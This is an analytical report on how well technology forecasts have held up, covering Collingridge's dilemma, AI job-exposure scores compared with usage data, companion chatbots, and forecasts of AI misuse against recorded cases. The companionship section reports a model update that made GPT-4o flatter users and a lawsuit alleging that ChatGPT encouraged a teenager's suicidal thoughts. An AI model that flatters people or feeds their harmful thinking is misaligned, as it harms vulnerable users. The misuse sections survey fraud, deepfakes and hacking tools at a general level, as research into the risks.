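### Missing parts and high prices

Video calls became routine only when cameras and bandwidth were cheap. Rosenberg showed that lasers were of little use to telephone companies until optical fibre was good enough to carry their light over long distances. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, carried 40,000.

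Before 1950 the prevailing view was that a few computers would meet the whole world's demand. That was reasonable for the machines of the time, one of which had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a huge room, but forecasters missed how much computers would improve. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences made the same mistake in 1940, when it called gas turbines for aircraft impractical because they would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

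Buyers may also have to reorganise before they can profit from a new technology. Dynamos date from the early 1880s, but only a quarter of American factories used electric power in 1910, partly because owners were reluctant to scrap buildings laid out for steam. By 1930, three-quarters did. Meanwhile, the old technology may improve. Shipbuilders cut the crews of sailing ships by about two-thirds between 1850 and 1880, just after the iron steamship arrived. A substitution curve with a fixed speed doesn't allow for such improvements.

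When a use depends on something that does not exist yet, assessors usually still foresee the use but misjudge its timing and scale. Most of the home services Paul Baran forecast came about, but much later than he expected. If nobody has imagined the missing part, though, assessors may miss the use altogether, as they did with ransomware when criminals had no safe way to collect the money.

### Other people's decisions

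A Picturephone subscriber in Pittsburgh in 1971 could see at most 32 other people. Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Labs, published a model of such services in 1974. In a simple version, households differ in how much they would pay each month if everyone had the service, spread evenly between nothing and a maximum V. If only a share s of households has it, each household values it at s times that amount. At a price p, the share that wants to join is then 1 − p / (V × s). The service is in balance when that equals s, which gives

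s × (1 − s) = p / V

If the price is 16 percent of V, the solutions are s = 0.2 and s = 0.8. If fewer than 20 percent of people subscribe, subscribers leave until nobody is left, but above that share the service grows until 80 percent have it.

The same price and the same tastes can therefore lead to either a complete failure or a service in most homes, so asking households what they would pay can't show which will happen. This makes forecasts of scale and timing less reliable. It has much less effect on forecasts of what people will do once they have joined, especially if they already have reasons to contact one another, as the researchers on the ARPANET did.

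A forecast can also influence the people who read it. Craig McCaw bought mobile phone licences partly because of a forecast that proved far too low. Moore's Law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip will keep doubling at regular intervals, became a plan that chipmakers followed. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann regards it as self-fulfilling for that reason.

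Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe a similar loop in energy planning that the British scholar David Collingridge called the "hedging circle". Planners build power stations to meet a high forecast of demand, to be on the safe side. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which makes the forecast look accurate.

Warnings can have the opposite effect, since people may prevent the harm that an assessor predicts. Because forecasts can change what happens, scale and timing are harder to predict, and forecasts of harm are particularly hard to judge. This matters least when a forecast's readers have little power over the outcome. Congress could do very little about how many bills and advertisements companies would mail, so its reading of OTA's postal study can't explain why the study was wrong.

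### Harms with a steady motive

Thieves and secret police want much the same things in every generation. Assessors who study their likely uses of a technology can therefore skip the hardest part of forecasting, which is guessing what people will want. New habits are harder to foresee because they don't begin with a known want. In 1985, for example, there was little sign that people wanted to send their friends 160-character text messages.

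*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, makes a parallel argument about pollution. It observes that new machines often do harm through familiar physical processes. A new engine that burns fuel will give off gases that chemists already understand, and industrial countries have controlled risks of this kind fairly well. They have had more trouble when the mechanism was previously unknown, as when chemists found in the 1970s that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. They have also had trouble when the harm depends on how people behave, as with smartphones and driving.

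The record only partly supports the argument about motives. American assessors of computing did foresee state surveillance and the trade in personal data, but they foresaw no larger a share of the main harms than Baran did of home services. The assessors barely mentioned ransomware or identity theft, even though the motive to steal is one of the steadiest. Knowing that somebody will try to steal doesn't help much in predicting a method that depends on things that don't exist yet.

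Assessors can also miss a use even when people have long had a motive for it, if they don't consider that motive. Governments have long wanted weapons, but the Asilomar statement on genetic engineering did not mention weapons.

Motives also do not show how far people will get in acting on them. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in his published comments on Rosenberg's paper, recalled that half a century earlier many people had feared that governments would use new technology for total control, and wrote that no such totalitarianism had come about. China's surveillance of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang has since come much closer to what they feared, but most governments with similar equipment have not gone nearly so far. Steady motives seem to help forecasters predict who will misuse a technology and for what purpose, but help little in predicting how, when or on what scale.

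### Collingridge's dilemma

If assessors miss so much, legislators might prefer to wait until the effects are visible. Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that waiting fails too. To avoid a harm, he reasoned, people must know that it is coming and must still be able to change the technology. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates the argument as a formal dilemma, which runs roughly as follows:

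1. A technology is at either an early or a late stage of its development.
2. At an early stage people could still change it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so.
3. At a late stage they know the harms, but change has become expensive and slow.
4. So at neither stage can people control it well.

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change its design and use, but nobody could have anticipated the air pollution or the dependence on oil. By the time these were obvious, changing the car also meant changing the many other technologies that had come to depend on it, a situation he called entrenchment.

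The claim that a technology's consequences can't be foreseen early is too strong as a general rule. OTA listed the weak points of electronic mail in 1985, when few Americans had it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives another exception, the many new products whose harms come from familiar materials. Croy points out that the electric car was a new technology in 1990, yet people could forecast its consequences far better than those of the car in 1908. Collingridge offered no test of when a technology is new enough for his argument to apply, but he seems to have been right about unplanned uses such as texting.

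Technologies do not always become hard to control once they are widely used. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the roads and then made manufacturers clean them up. According to the UCLA Law Review article, nuclear power and civil aviation became safe because a fairly small number of expert operators could build in several layers of protection, and because hardly anyone opposed strict control. Late control is good enough only if the damage in the meantime is reversible and there is political support for acting. In 1987 OTA advised Congress to wait for better evidence on workplace monitoring, but when the evidence came Congress still passed no general law.

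Collingridge advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and cheaply and undo at little cost, because he did not think better prediction would solve the problem. He preferred many small units to a few large ones and wanted to keep several technical options open. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

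Croy's main objection is that this remedy still requires prediction. Flexibility costs money, and people can't know how much of it to buy without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. Collingridge had already argued that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what conditions it will face. Croy answers that this may show which system is more flexible, but not that the flexibility is worth its price.

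Suppose a city can buy one large computer system, or several small ones that cost $3 million more in total. If the purchase is a mistake, the city loses $10 million on the large system but only $2 million on the small ones. The extra $3 million is worth paying if the chance of a mistake is more than 3/8, or 37.5 percent. Croy is right that the city needs a forecast, but it only has to estimate how often such choices go wrong, not what will go wrong. Past forecasts help with that estimate. Mullins found that 64 percent of long-range technology forecasts failed, so a city relying on one should probably buy the small systems.

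The rules for genetic engineering that followed Asilomar worked much as Collingridge recommended, since the National Institutes of Health could relax them as evidence came in. But some choices cannot be made reversible, such as releasing an organism that can reproduce. Croy's weaker proposal is that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct.

### Assessment without prediction

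Emilio Daddario denied in the 1960s that technology assessment was forecasting. In *Real-time technology assessment* (2002), Guston and Sarewitz argued more fully that it doesn't have to be. Nobody can predict a particular hurricane far in advance, but building codes and emergency plans still reduce the damage. Central bankers change interest rates slightly, watch what happens and adjust. Guston and Sarewitz concluded that good decisions require close monitoring and small steps, much as Collingridge advised, rather than accurate predictions.

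One proposal was for social scientists to work alongside laboratory researchers from the start. Its example was nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, on which the American government was spending more than $400 million in 2001. The social scientists would study how society had responded to similar technologies, map who was researching what, and track changes in public attitudes. They would also bring researchers and the public together to discuss scenarios.

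One idea at the time was to release tiny crystals into polluted air to capture the pollutants. People might well worry about breathing in the crystals, and real-time assessment would let the researchers learn about that worry before anyone had a product to defend.

Anticipatory governance grew out of this work. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), Guston describes it as a society-wide capacity to manage new technologies while they can still be managed. It combines foresight, public engagement and the integration of social scientists into laboratories. Guston claims that it can contribute to more humane technology, but not that it solves the problem of control.

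Scenarios involve judgements about the future. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) describes the NanoFutures project, which kept only plausible visions of nanotechnology and then presented them to a range of affected groups. Selin acknowledges that it is difficult to say what makes a vision plausible. Calling a vision plausible is a weak forecast, and it can be wrong for the same reasons as other forecasts. In 1980 a panel of telephone executives might easily have rejected a scenario with a mobile phone in every pocket as implausible.

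### Speculative ethics

Nordmann's 2007 paper criticised ethicists who reason in what he called "if and then" form. They begin with something that might become possible, such as a link between brains and machines, and then, as if it were already real, describe a consequence that needs attention now, such as machines that read people's thoughts. In the most extreme example, the possibility of stopping ageing becomes a reason to call anyone who objects to the research complicit in murder. Nordmann argued that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to remote possibilities neglect the technologies already changing their lives.

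Some of his examples are now less speculative than others. Nobody has stopped ageing, and building things molecule by molecule has not brought the abundance that some people expected. But brain implants can now turn a paralysed person's attempts to speak into words, and in 2024 Colorado extended its privacy law to data from people's nervous systems. The debate about heritable gene editing also looked speculative for decades, but because of it the objections were ready when He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins in 2018.

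One reply to Nordmann is that a severe enough harm is worth preparing for even if it is unlikely. That is true of any one harm, but there are far more imaginable harms than people to study them, so choosing among them still requires some forecast of how likely each is.

Nordmann's later paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, extended his criticism to anticipatory governance. Firefighters can train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power station without any theory of the future, because aeroplanes and power stations already exist. But people in a society transformed by technology would have different values from ours, so he thinks it paternalistic to judge their technology for them. He also thinks that focusing too much on the future makes people overlook the present. His example is fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock. It was an old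 idea, but it surprised policymakers who expected energy to depend on the latest science.

Guston had already argued in 2013, in a remark Nordmann quotes, that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future may help to perpetuate present injustices. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, argues, mainly from computing, that speculation lets people raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, answers that Nordmann's idea of anticipation is too narrow. Some people do try to predict the future, but others examine together how plausible and desirable imagined futures are, and Urueña thinks governance needs this second kind of anticipation. Their views are close on this, since Nordmann also wants people to scrutinise the promises of researchers and companies.

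### Grading a practice that doesn't predict

A practice that makes no predictions can't be judged by their accuracy, so it is hard to tell good practitioners from bad ones. But Guston and Sarewitz proposed a test in which assessors would write a first scenario with a laboratory, let its researchers discuss it with members of the public, and record whether the scenario and the researchers' plans changed. They hypothesized that such discussions lead researchers to strengthen the good effects of their work and reduce the bad ones. Guston (2012), in *Anticipatory Governance for Sustainability*, later listed changes in research agendas and laboratory practice among the outcomes.

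The test measures influence, which matters but isn't always for the better. If a laboratory dropped a useful project because of a far-fetched scenario, the test would count that as a success. Aykut et al. also warn that official knowledge about the future can narrow what people think is possible.

To find out whether the changes were improvements, someone would have to check years later whether the feared effects appeared where researchers had made no changes. This would mean grading the scenarios as forecasts. Assessors could prepare by giving each scenario a date and a rough probability. They could later use Brier scores to test whether their judgments of plausibility were better than guessing.

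## What people were expected to do with AI and what they do

The best-known forecasts of ordinary AI use are occupational exposure scores, which estimate how much of a job's work AI could do or speed up. Bodies such as the OECD and the International Monetary Fund use these scores to describe which workers AI may affect. The scores can now be checked against figures that AI companies publish on what their customers do with AI.

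### How an exposure score works

Most scores start with O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks people do in about 900 occupations. Raters judge whether AI could help with each task, then add up the results:

exposure = Σ (wᵢ × sᵢ)

Here wᵢ is task i's share of the job and sᵢ is its score, from 0 to 1.

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) set the scoring rule that most later researchers follow. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, 0.5 if that would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. Core tasks count twice as much as supplementary ones.

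An invented job has four core tasks, each weighted 0.2, and two supplementary tasks, each weighted 0.1. Two core tasks score 1, one core and one supplementary task score 0.5 because they need software that doesn't exist yet, and the rest score 0. The job's exposure is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.55. It would be 0.40 if the tasks needing new software got no credit, and 0.70 if they got full credit.

### The jobs that looked safe in 2013

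Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, assessed whole occupations instead of tasks. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They then described every occupation with nine O\*NET ratings covering three things they thought machines did badly: handling objects in cluttered places, creativity and social skill. They trained a statistical model on the ratings and labels of the 70 occupations and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation.

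Frey and Osborne put 47 percent of American employment in occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7. They thought these occupations could be automated "perhaps" within a decade or two. Their model matched their own labels well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfection 1. The score shows only that their judgements were consistent with one another, not that they were right.

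Frey and Osborne thought creative and social work was the safest from automation. They gave mental health counsellors a 0.0048 probability of being automated, clergy 0.0081, writers 0.038, developers of software applications 0.042 and mathematicians 0.047. AI models now do a good deal of writing, programming and mathematics. Frey and Osborne had argued that computers would struggle with creativity because nobody could state what people value clearly enough to put it in a program. Language models avoided this problem by learning from examples, which is how Frey and Osborne expected machines to take over many other tasks.

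"The Future of Employment" partly anticipated the change in programming. It says that software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable", but its model gave application developers a very low probability of automation, probably because the job rates highly for originality.

"The Future of Employment" estimated whether machines could replace whole jobs, so heavy use of AI by software developers who still have jobs doesn't refute its 0.042 probability for that occupation. Its two-decade forecast also runs until 2033. But the wage pattern it expected already looks wrong for AI use. It found that low-paid, less educated workers were the most at risk, while Eloundou and colleagues found that higher-paid jobs were more exposed. In data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the quarter of workers whose jobs see the most AI use earn 47 percent more than those whose jobs see none.

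*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares several sets of scores and finds that Frey's estimates have very little in common with later measures based on what language models can do or what people do with them.

### Grading the 2023 scores

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 percent of American workers had jobs in which language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks, and 19 percent had jobs in which they could affect at least half. They wrote that they were not predicting when anyone would adopt the technology. Under the lexicon Mullins used for old forecasts, these figures would not count as forecasts because they are stated with "could." Their ranking of tasks can still be tested by checking whether people use AI more for the tasks with high scores.

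The ratings were not very reliable. Human raters and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that also rated the tasks, agreed on 81 percent of tasks about whether a language model alone would be enough. Each judged it enough for only about 15 percent of tasks, so two raters guessing at that rate would have agreed about 75 percent of the time.

Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) compared Eloundou and colleagues' scores with several months of Claude use. Tasks scored 0.5 or 1 accounted for 97 percent of use. This is a kind of recall, weighted by use, and it is far above the 60 or 70 percent for Baran's 1970 list of home services. However, these tasks make up about 55 percent of all tasks, so the figure is high partly because the list is long. The tasks scored 1 are a better sign of skill, since they make up about 14 percent of all tasks but accounted for 68 percent of use.

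Precision is much lower. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) used a test sample of 3,391 tasks, of which the 2023 scores rated 1,863 as feasible. Claude users were doing 257 of those, or 14 percent, often enough at work to pass Anthropic's threshold. People may be doing some of the rest with other companies' products, and some probably require software or permission that users don't yet have. For example, Eloundou and colleagues gave their highest score to the task of authorising drug refills and sending prescription details to pharmacies, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude do it. A forecast with no date can always be described as early, so the 14 percent measures only its first three years.

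Across 756 occupations, Mouchel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between the 2023 scores and observed Claude use, which means the scores account for about 41 percent of the variation. This overstates the forecast's accuracy, because Anthropic's measure of use counts a task only if the 2023 scores had already rated it feasible. Among the feasible tasks, the scores barely predicted which ones people would use Claude for. When a task that Claude users did was compared with one they didn't, the task they did had the higher score about 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The high share of use on top-scoring tasks probably comes from a small number of very popular ones, such as writing code.

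*Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) compares a corrected exposure score with a 2024 population survey in which workers reported their own AI use, so the check doesn't depend on any company's logs. The rank correlation over 333 occupations was 0.28, weaker than in checks based on company logs. The survey had few respondents in many occupations, which would weaken the correlation even if the score were good, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

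The weight of 0.5 for missing software strongly affects estimates of exposure. Using the same 2023 ratings, Mouchel and colleagues recalculated how many Americans work in occupations with an exposure above one half. The number was 5.5 million with a weight of 0, 36.2 million with a weight of 0.5, and 74.1 million with a weight of 1. Data cannot settle which weight is right, because that depends on how much the possibility of building the software should count today.

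They also built a new score by having seven AI models rate the tasks after reading recent news and research, then adjusting the result to fit Claude use. The table compares this score with the older estimates for four jobs. The first column is a probability of full automation and the others are shares of work, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Job | Frey and Osborne | Eloundou and colleagues | Mouchel and colleagues |
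|---|---|---|---|
| Court reporter | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Paralegal | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Market research analyst | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Paediatrician | 0.004 (all physicians) | 0.48 | 0.05 |

Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs must predict how people will use it and how that use will change employment, and there is less evidence to check them against. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI. But they found that workers aged 22 to 25 were about 14 percent less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that was only just statistically significant.

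### What the companies' logs contain

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) matched more than four million conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. Software development and writing made up nearly half of the use. In about 36 percent of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. The paper classed 57 percent of use as augmentation, in which a person learns from Claude or works on something with it, and 43 percent as automation, in which Claude does the task with little help.

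ChatGPT's logs look very different. In 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, Aaron Chatterji of OpenAI, the Harvard economist David Deming and colleagues analysed a sample that OpenAI put at 1.5 million conversations. Nearly 80 percent of use was for practical guidance, seeking information, and writing. Only about 4 percent of messages were for programming, and more than 70 percent were unrelated to paid work. Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that teachers used ChatGPT most for recording information, not teaching, and that sales staff used it most for making decisions and solving problems. He concluded that people use ChatGPT in such general ways that it applies to every job. If he is right, a list of an occupation's distinctive tasks is a poor guide to how its workers mainly use AI.

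The uses of Claude have changed too. The Decoder (2026) reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 percent of traffic on Claude's website in the three months to February 2026. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations outside its separate programming tool by what people got from them. The most common results were explanations (17 percent), documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent). Personal use made up about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends, when people turned from business letters and slides to emotional support, medical questions and investment advice.

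None of these figures describes the public. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that work in computing and mathematics makes up 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 3.4 percent of American employment. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs and generate 0.7 percent of conversations. Yin and Ogut built the same exposure score from different logs and used each version to estimate AI's effect on employment. Switching from Claude's consumer users to its business users reversed the sign of the estimate. They also calculated that if a government divided a $10 billion retraining fund using a ranking based on the logs, 39 percent would go to occupations that a ranking weighted by the actual workforce doesn't identify as exposed.

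Each company's data has its own gaps. Anthropic's software assigned each conversation to the closest O\*NET task, so a teenager's short story can look like a professional writer's work in the data, and nobody knows the user's real job. Claude also does a growing share of its work in long sessions in which it acts on its own, and Anthropic says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. The ChatGPT study covered consumer accounts, so it missed companies that buy access for their staff. Neither company can see what its users do with a rival's product, or whether an answer was any good. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a handful of laboratories hold the data and that their analyses often answer the laboratories' own questions.

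### Companionship and advice

Exposure scores start from the tasks of paid jobs, so they leave out unpaid emotional support, such as listening to a friend's troubles. The Office of Technology Assessment left a similar gap in 1982, when it based its list of uses for electronic mail on what people sent by post. Frey and Osborne did consider counsellors and clergy, who give such support for pay, and rated their jobs among the least likely to be automated. Those jobs still exist, but a great many people now talk to chatbots about problems they might once have taken to a counsellor or priest, or kept to themselves.

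Some people foresaw early that users might confide in AI and rely on it. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him write it, but when she tried it she soon asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum was alarmed by how readily people confided in it, and in 1976 he wrote a book arguing that computers should not take on such roles. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a 2021 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, warned that people might think of conversational AI as human and rely on it too much.

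In August 2024, OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety report on a model that could hold spoken conversations. Early testers had used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI warned that users might form social relationships with the AI and need other people less, which could help lonely people but might damage healthy relationships. It said it would study this further.

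This forecast was late, because Replika had been selling AI companions since 2017 and Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, already had millions of users. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida had died by suicide after months of conversations with one of Character.AI's characters. His mother sued the company that October.

Only 1.9 percent of messages in the ChatGPT study concerned relationships and personal reflection, but at 18 billion messages a week, that is about 340 million. The study left out users who said they were under 18 and did not cover dedicated companion services. A share of messages also doesn't show how many people sent them. An assessor who ranked uses by their share of traffic would have put this one near the bottom, as Lawrence Roberts did with messages on the ARPANET.

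After its warning, OpenAI studied the risk before it took precautions. In March 2025 the company and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. Those who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they had chosen how much to use it, so the trial couldn't show which caused which. A month later OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. Although it had described the risk nine months before, the company then wrote that its safety work had not focused on people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it said it had seen less of a year earlier.

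The main precautions came after deaths and lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September. In October, 14 months after the system card, it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. It also estimated that about 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations in November, and a California law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026.

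Nobody can say whether earlier controls would have saved either boy, but the delay is hard to blame on a lack of foresight. The harm came from a kind of use that kept customers coming back, so the companies had less reason to discourage it than deliberate misuse. The scientists at Asilomar, by contrast, paused experiments that could have endangered their own laboratories first.

### Gains at work

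Most people who use AI heavily think it helps them. In an Anthropic survey launched in April 2026, 86 percent of about 9,700 Claude users reported gains in the speed of their work, 82 percent in its scope and 69 percent in its quality. The sample leans towards enthusiasts, since Anthropic left out people who rarely used Claude, and about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics.

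The respondents judged these gains themselves, and people can be badly wrong about this. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a research group that tests AI models, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to treat what users report with caution.

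Earlier forecasters had different expectations for science. Frey and Osborne thought that computers would complement creative scientists and engineers instead of replacing them. Eloundou and colleagues expected language models to matter less in science, because occupations that rely on science and critical thinking got lower exposure scores in their data than those that rely on programming and writing. They may have been right about the skills but overlooked how much scientists write and program. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 34 percent of 207,049 research sessions with Claude. Surveyed scientists, however, rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

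An exposure score adds up tasks as if they were independent, although Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that some tasks can't be finished until others are. A scientist who analyses data twice as fast still has to wait for the experiment that produces the data.

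## Forecasts of AI misuse and the recorded cases

If steady motives make a use easier to predict, forecasters should have had less trouble predicting deliberate misuse of AI than its use for companionship. Between 2018 and 2021, four groups forecast how people would use AI to cause harm, and enough has happened since to check much of what they predicted.

### How the forecasts were made

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) built on a February 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford with specialists in AI safety, computer security, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. It described 19 scenarios, looking about five years ahead. Eight were digital, such as automated scam messages tailored to each victim and faster discovery of software flaws. Five were physical, mostly drones and other robots used as weapons. Six were political, including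 mass surveillance, personalised disinformation and realistic fake videos of state leaders. The researchers expected AI to let more people carry out familiar attacks, and to do so more often. They wrote that the scenarios were neither definitive forecasts nor a complete list.

In February 2019, University College London (UCL) gathered 31 people from universities, government, the police and companies to rank crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Small groups sorted the crimes on a grid four times, by harm, by profit to the criminal (which could be terror or revenge as well as money), by how achievable the crime was, and by how hard it would be to defeat. The organisers rescaled each rating so that the average was zero and combined the four:

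severity = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

A crime that is easy (1.0) and hard to stop (0.5) but has below-average harm (−0.5) and profit (−0.5) scores min(1.5, −1.0) = −1.0, so common but minor crimes rank near the bottom. Impersonation with fake audio or video ranked first. The others in the top group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), attacks on systems that AI controls, large-scale blackmail, and fake news written by AI.

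In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. It released the larger versions in steps over nine months while watching for misuse.

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) listed 21 risks and marked each as "observed" or "anticipated". They marked disinformation, fraud and malicious code as "anticipated". They relied mainly on published research and news reports, supplemented by their own experience at DeepMind. They left out models that handle images and risks that depended on capabilities several years away.

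These forecasts were less independent than they look. Miles Brundage and Jack Clark worked on both the 2018 study and OpenAI's report on GPT-2. The UCL organisers wrote that a news story during their workshop had underlined how achievable AI-written fake news was. That story was probably the announcement of GPT-2. Later lists reused the same categories. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, started from the DeepMind taxonomy partly because researchers cited that taxonomy so often.

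### What the records contain

Few cases of AI misuse were recorded at first. In a survey cited by Brundage and colleagues, 62 percent of people at a computer security conference expected attackers to use AI within 12 months, but there is little public evidence of such attacks from that year. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI's monitoring of online forums had found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who understood the model poorly, and no large-scale misuse. They concluded that the threat from low-skilled users was less immediate than OpenAI had thought. They also forecast that an easy-to-use interface would let unskilled people do harm, but said it was hard to predict when. ChatGPT provided such an interface three years later.

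Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, collected 191 cases that the press and social media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. They counted each tactic in a case separately, which gave 249 entries, and sorted these by the user's apparent goal. Influencing opinion made up 27 percent of entries, making money from products and services 21 percent, and fraud 18 percent. Terrorism and extremism accounted for 1.6 percent and cyberattacks for 1.2 percent. Most users needed very little technical skill.

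AI companies have recorded a different pattern of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has eight case studies, including three on scams and four on covert influence operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities). Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to make tools for attacks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

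One company banned hundreds of accounts for a kind of misuse that barely appeared in the data from press reports. Models became much better at programming between the two periods, which explains part of the gap. But Marchal and colleagues had also warned that their data would miss covert attacks, because companies often keep them private and reporters prefer stories about people.

| Kind of misuse | What forecasters expected | Recorded cases |
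|---|---|---|
| Impersonation for fraud | Named in all four forecasts, and first in the UCL ranking | Common |
| Covert influence and political fakes | Named in all four | Common, with unclear effects on opinion |
| Hacking and malicious code | Prominent in 2018, in the middle of the UCL ranking | Rare in the press in 2023–24, common in company records since 2025 |
| Cheap mass-produced content | Fake reviews and forgery near the bottom of the UCL ranking | Common |
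| Sexual imagery | On neither of the lists that covered images | Common |
| Vehicles, drones and robots as weapons | Five of the 19 scenarios from 2018, and one of UCL's top six crimes | Rare outside wars |
| Attacks on AI models themselves | Expected in 2018 to become more typical | Two real cases in 2023–24, copying of models by 2026 |

The forecasts had good precision for digital and political misuse, and one of the most specific came true almost on schedule. In February 2018, Brundage and colleagues wrote that chatbots might eventually pose as another person in a video chat. By early 2024, a finance worker had sent $25 million to fraudsters who had faked several colleagues on a video call. This was within the margin of Mullins's 30 percent rule, under which a five-year forecast from February 2018 counts as right until August 2024.

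The same researchers also predicted that convincing fakes would make it easier to deny genuine evidence. Marchal and colleagues found public figures doing this, including an Indian politician who dismissed embarrassing recordings as AI fakes.

The forecast that AI would spread skills took longer to come true. IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that, as late as October 2025, OpenAI saw no sign that attackers were getting novel offensive capabilities from its models, and mostly saw criminals adding AI to what they already did. By September 2026, according to CyberScoop's summary, Anthropic was reporting that AI had removed the advantage in skill that state hackers once held over lone criminals. One of Anthropic's cases was a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for attacking software. Anthropic has reasons to make its findings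 sound important, since it sells access to its models and markets itself as careful, but the cases are specific.

The forecasts of robots as weapons have been the least accurate so far. The UCL delegates thought attacks with driverless vehicles were highly achievable, but criminals and terrorists still use vehicles with human drivers. The forecast runs to 2034, so it could still prove correct. The delegates were also more confident that AI could drive a car into a crowd than that it could carry out cyberattacks, and that order now looks wrong.

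They also ranked forgery last, because they were thinking of paintings that would have to fool a gallery. The imitations that appeared were cheap books, articles and product listings. Brundage and colleagues foresaw that someone might flood information channels with noise as a deliberate attack, but much of the flood has come from people who want advertising revenue and don't care how it affects the channel.

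### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, video or audio recording of a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. The word comes from the name of a Reddit user who posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces in late 2017. Brundage and colleagues published their study a few months later. Its 19 scenarios include a chatbot that poses as someone in a video chat and fake videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks, but none involves sexual imagery.

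The press also warned of political deception. *Sociotechnical imaginaries and public communication*, a study of press coverage of AI, quotes an expert who expected deepfakes to spread before a presidential election in "shadowy campaigns to sway public opinion".

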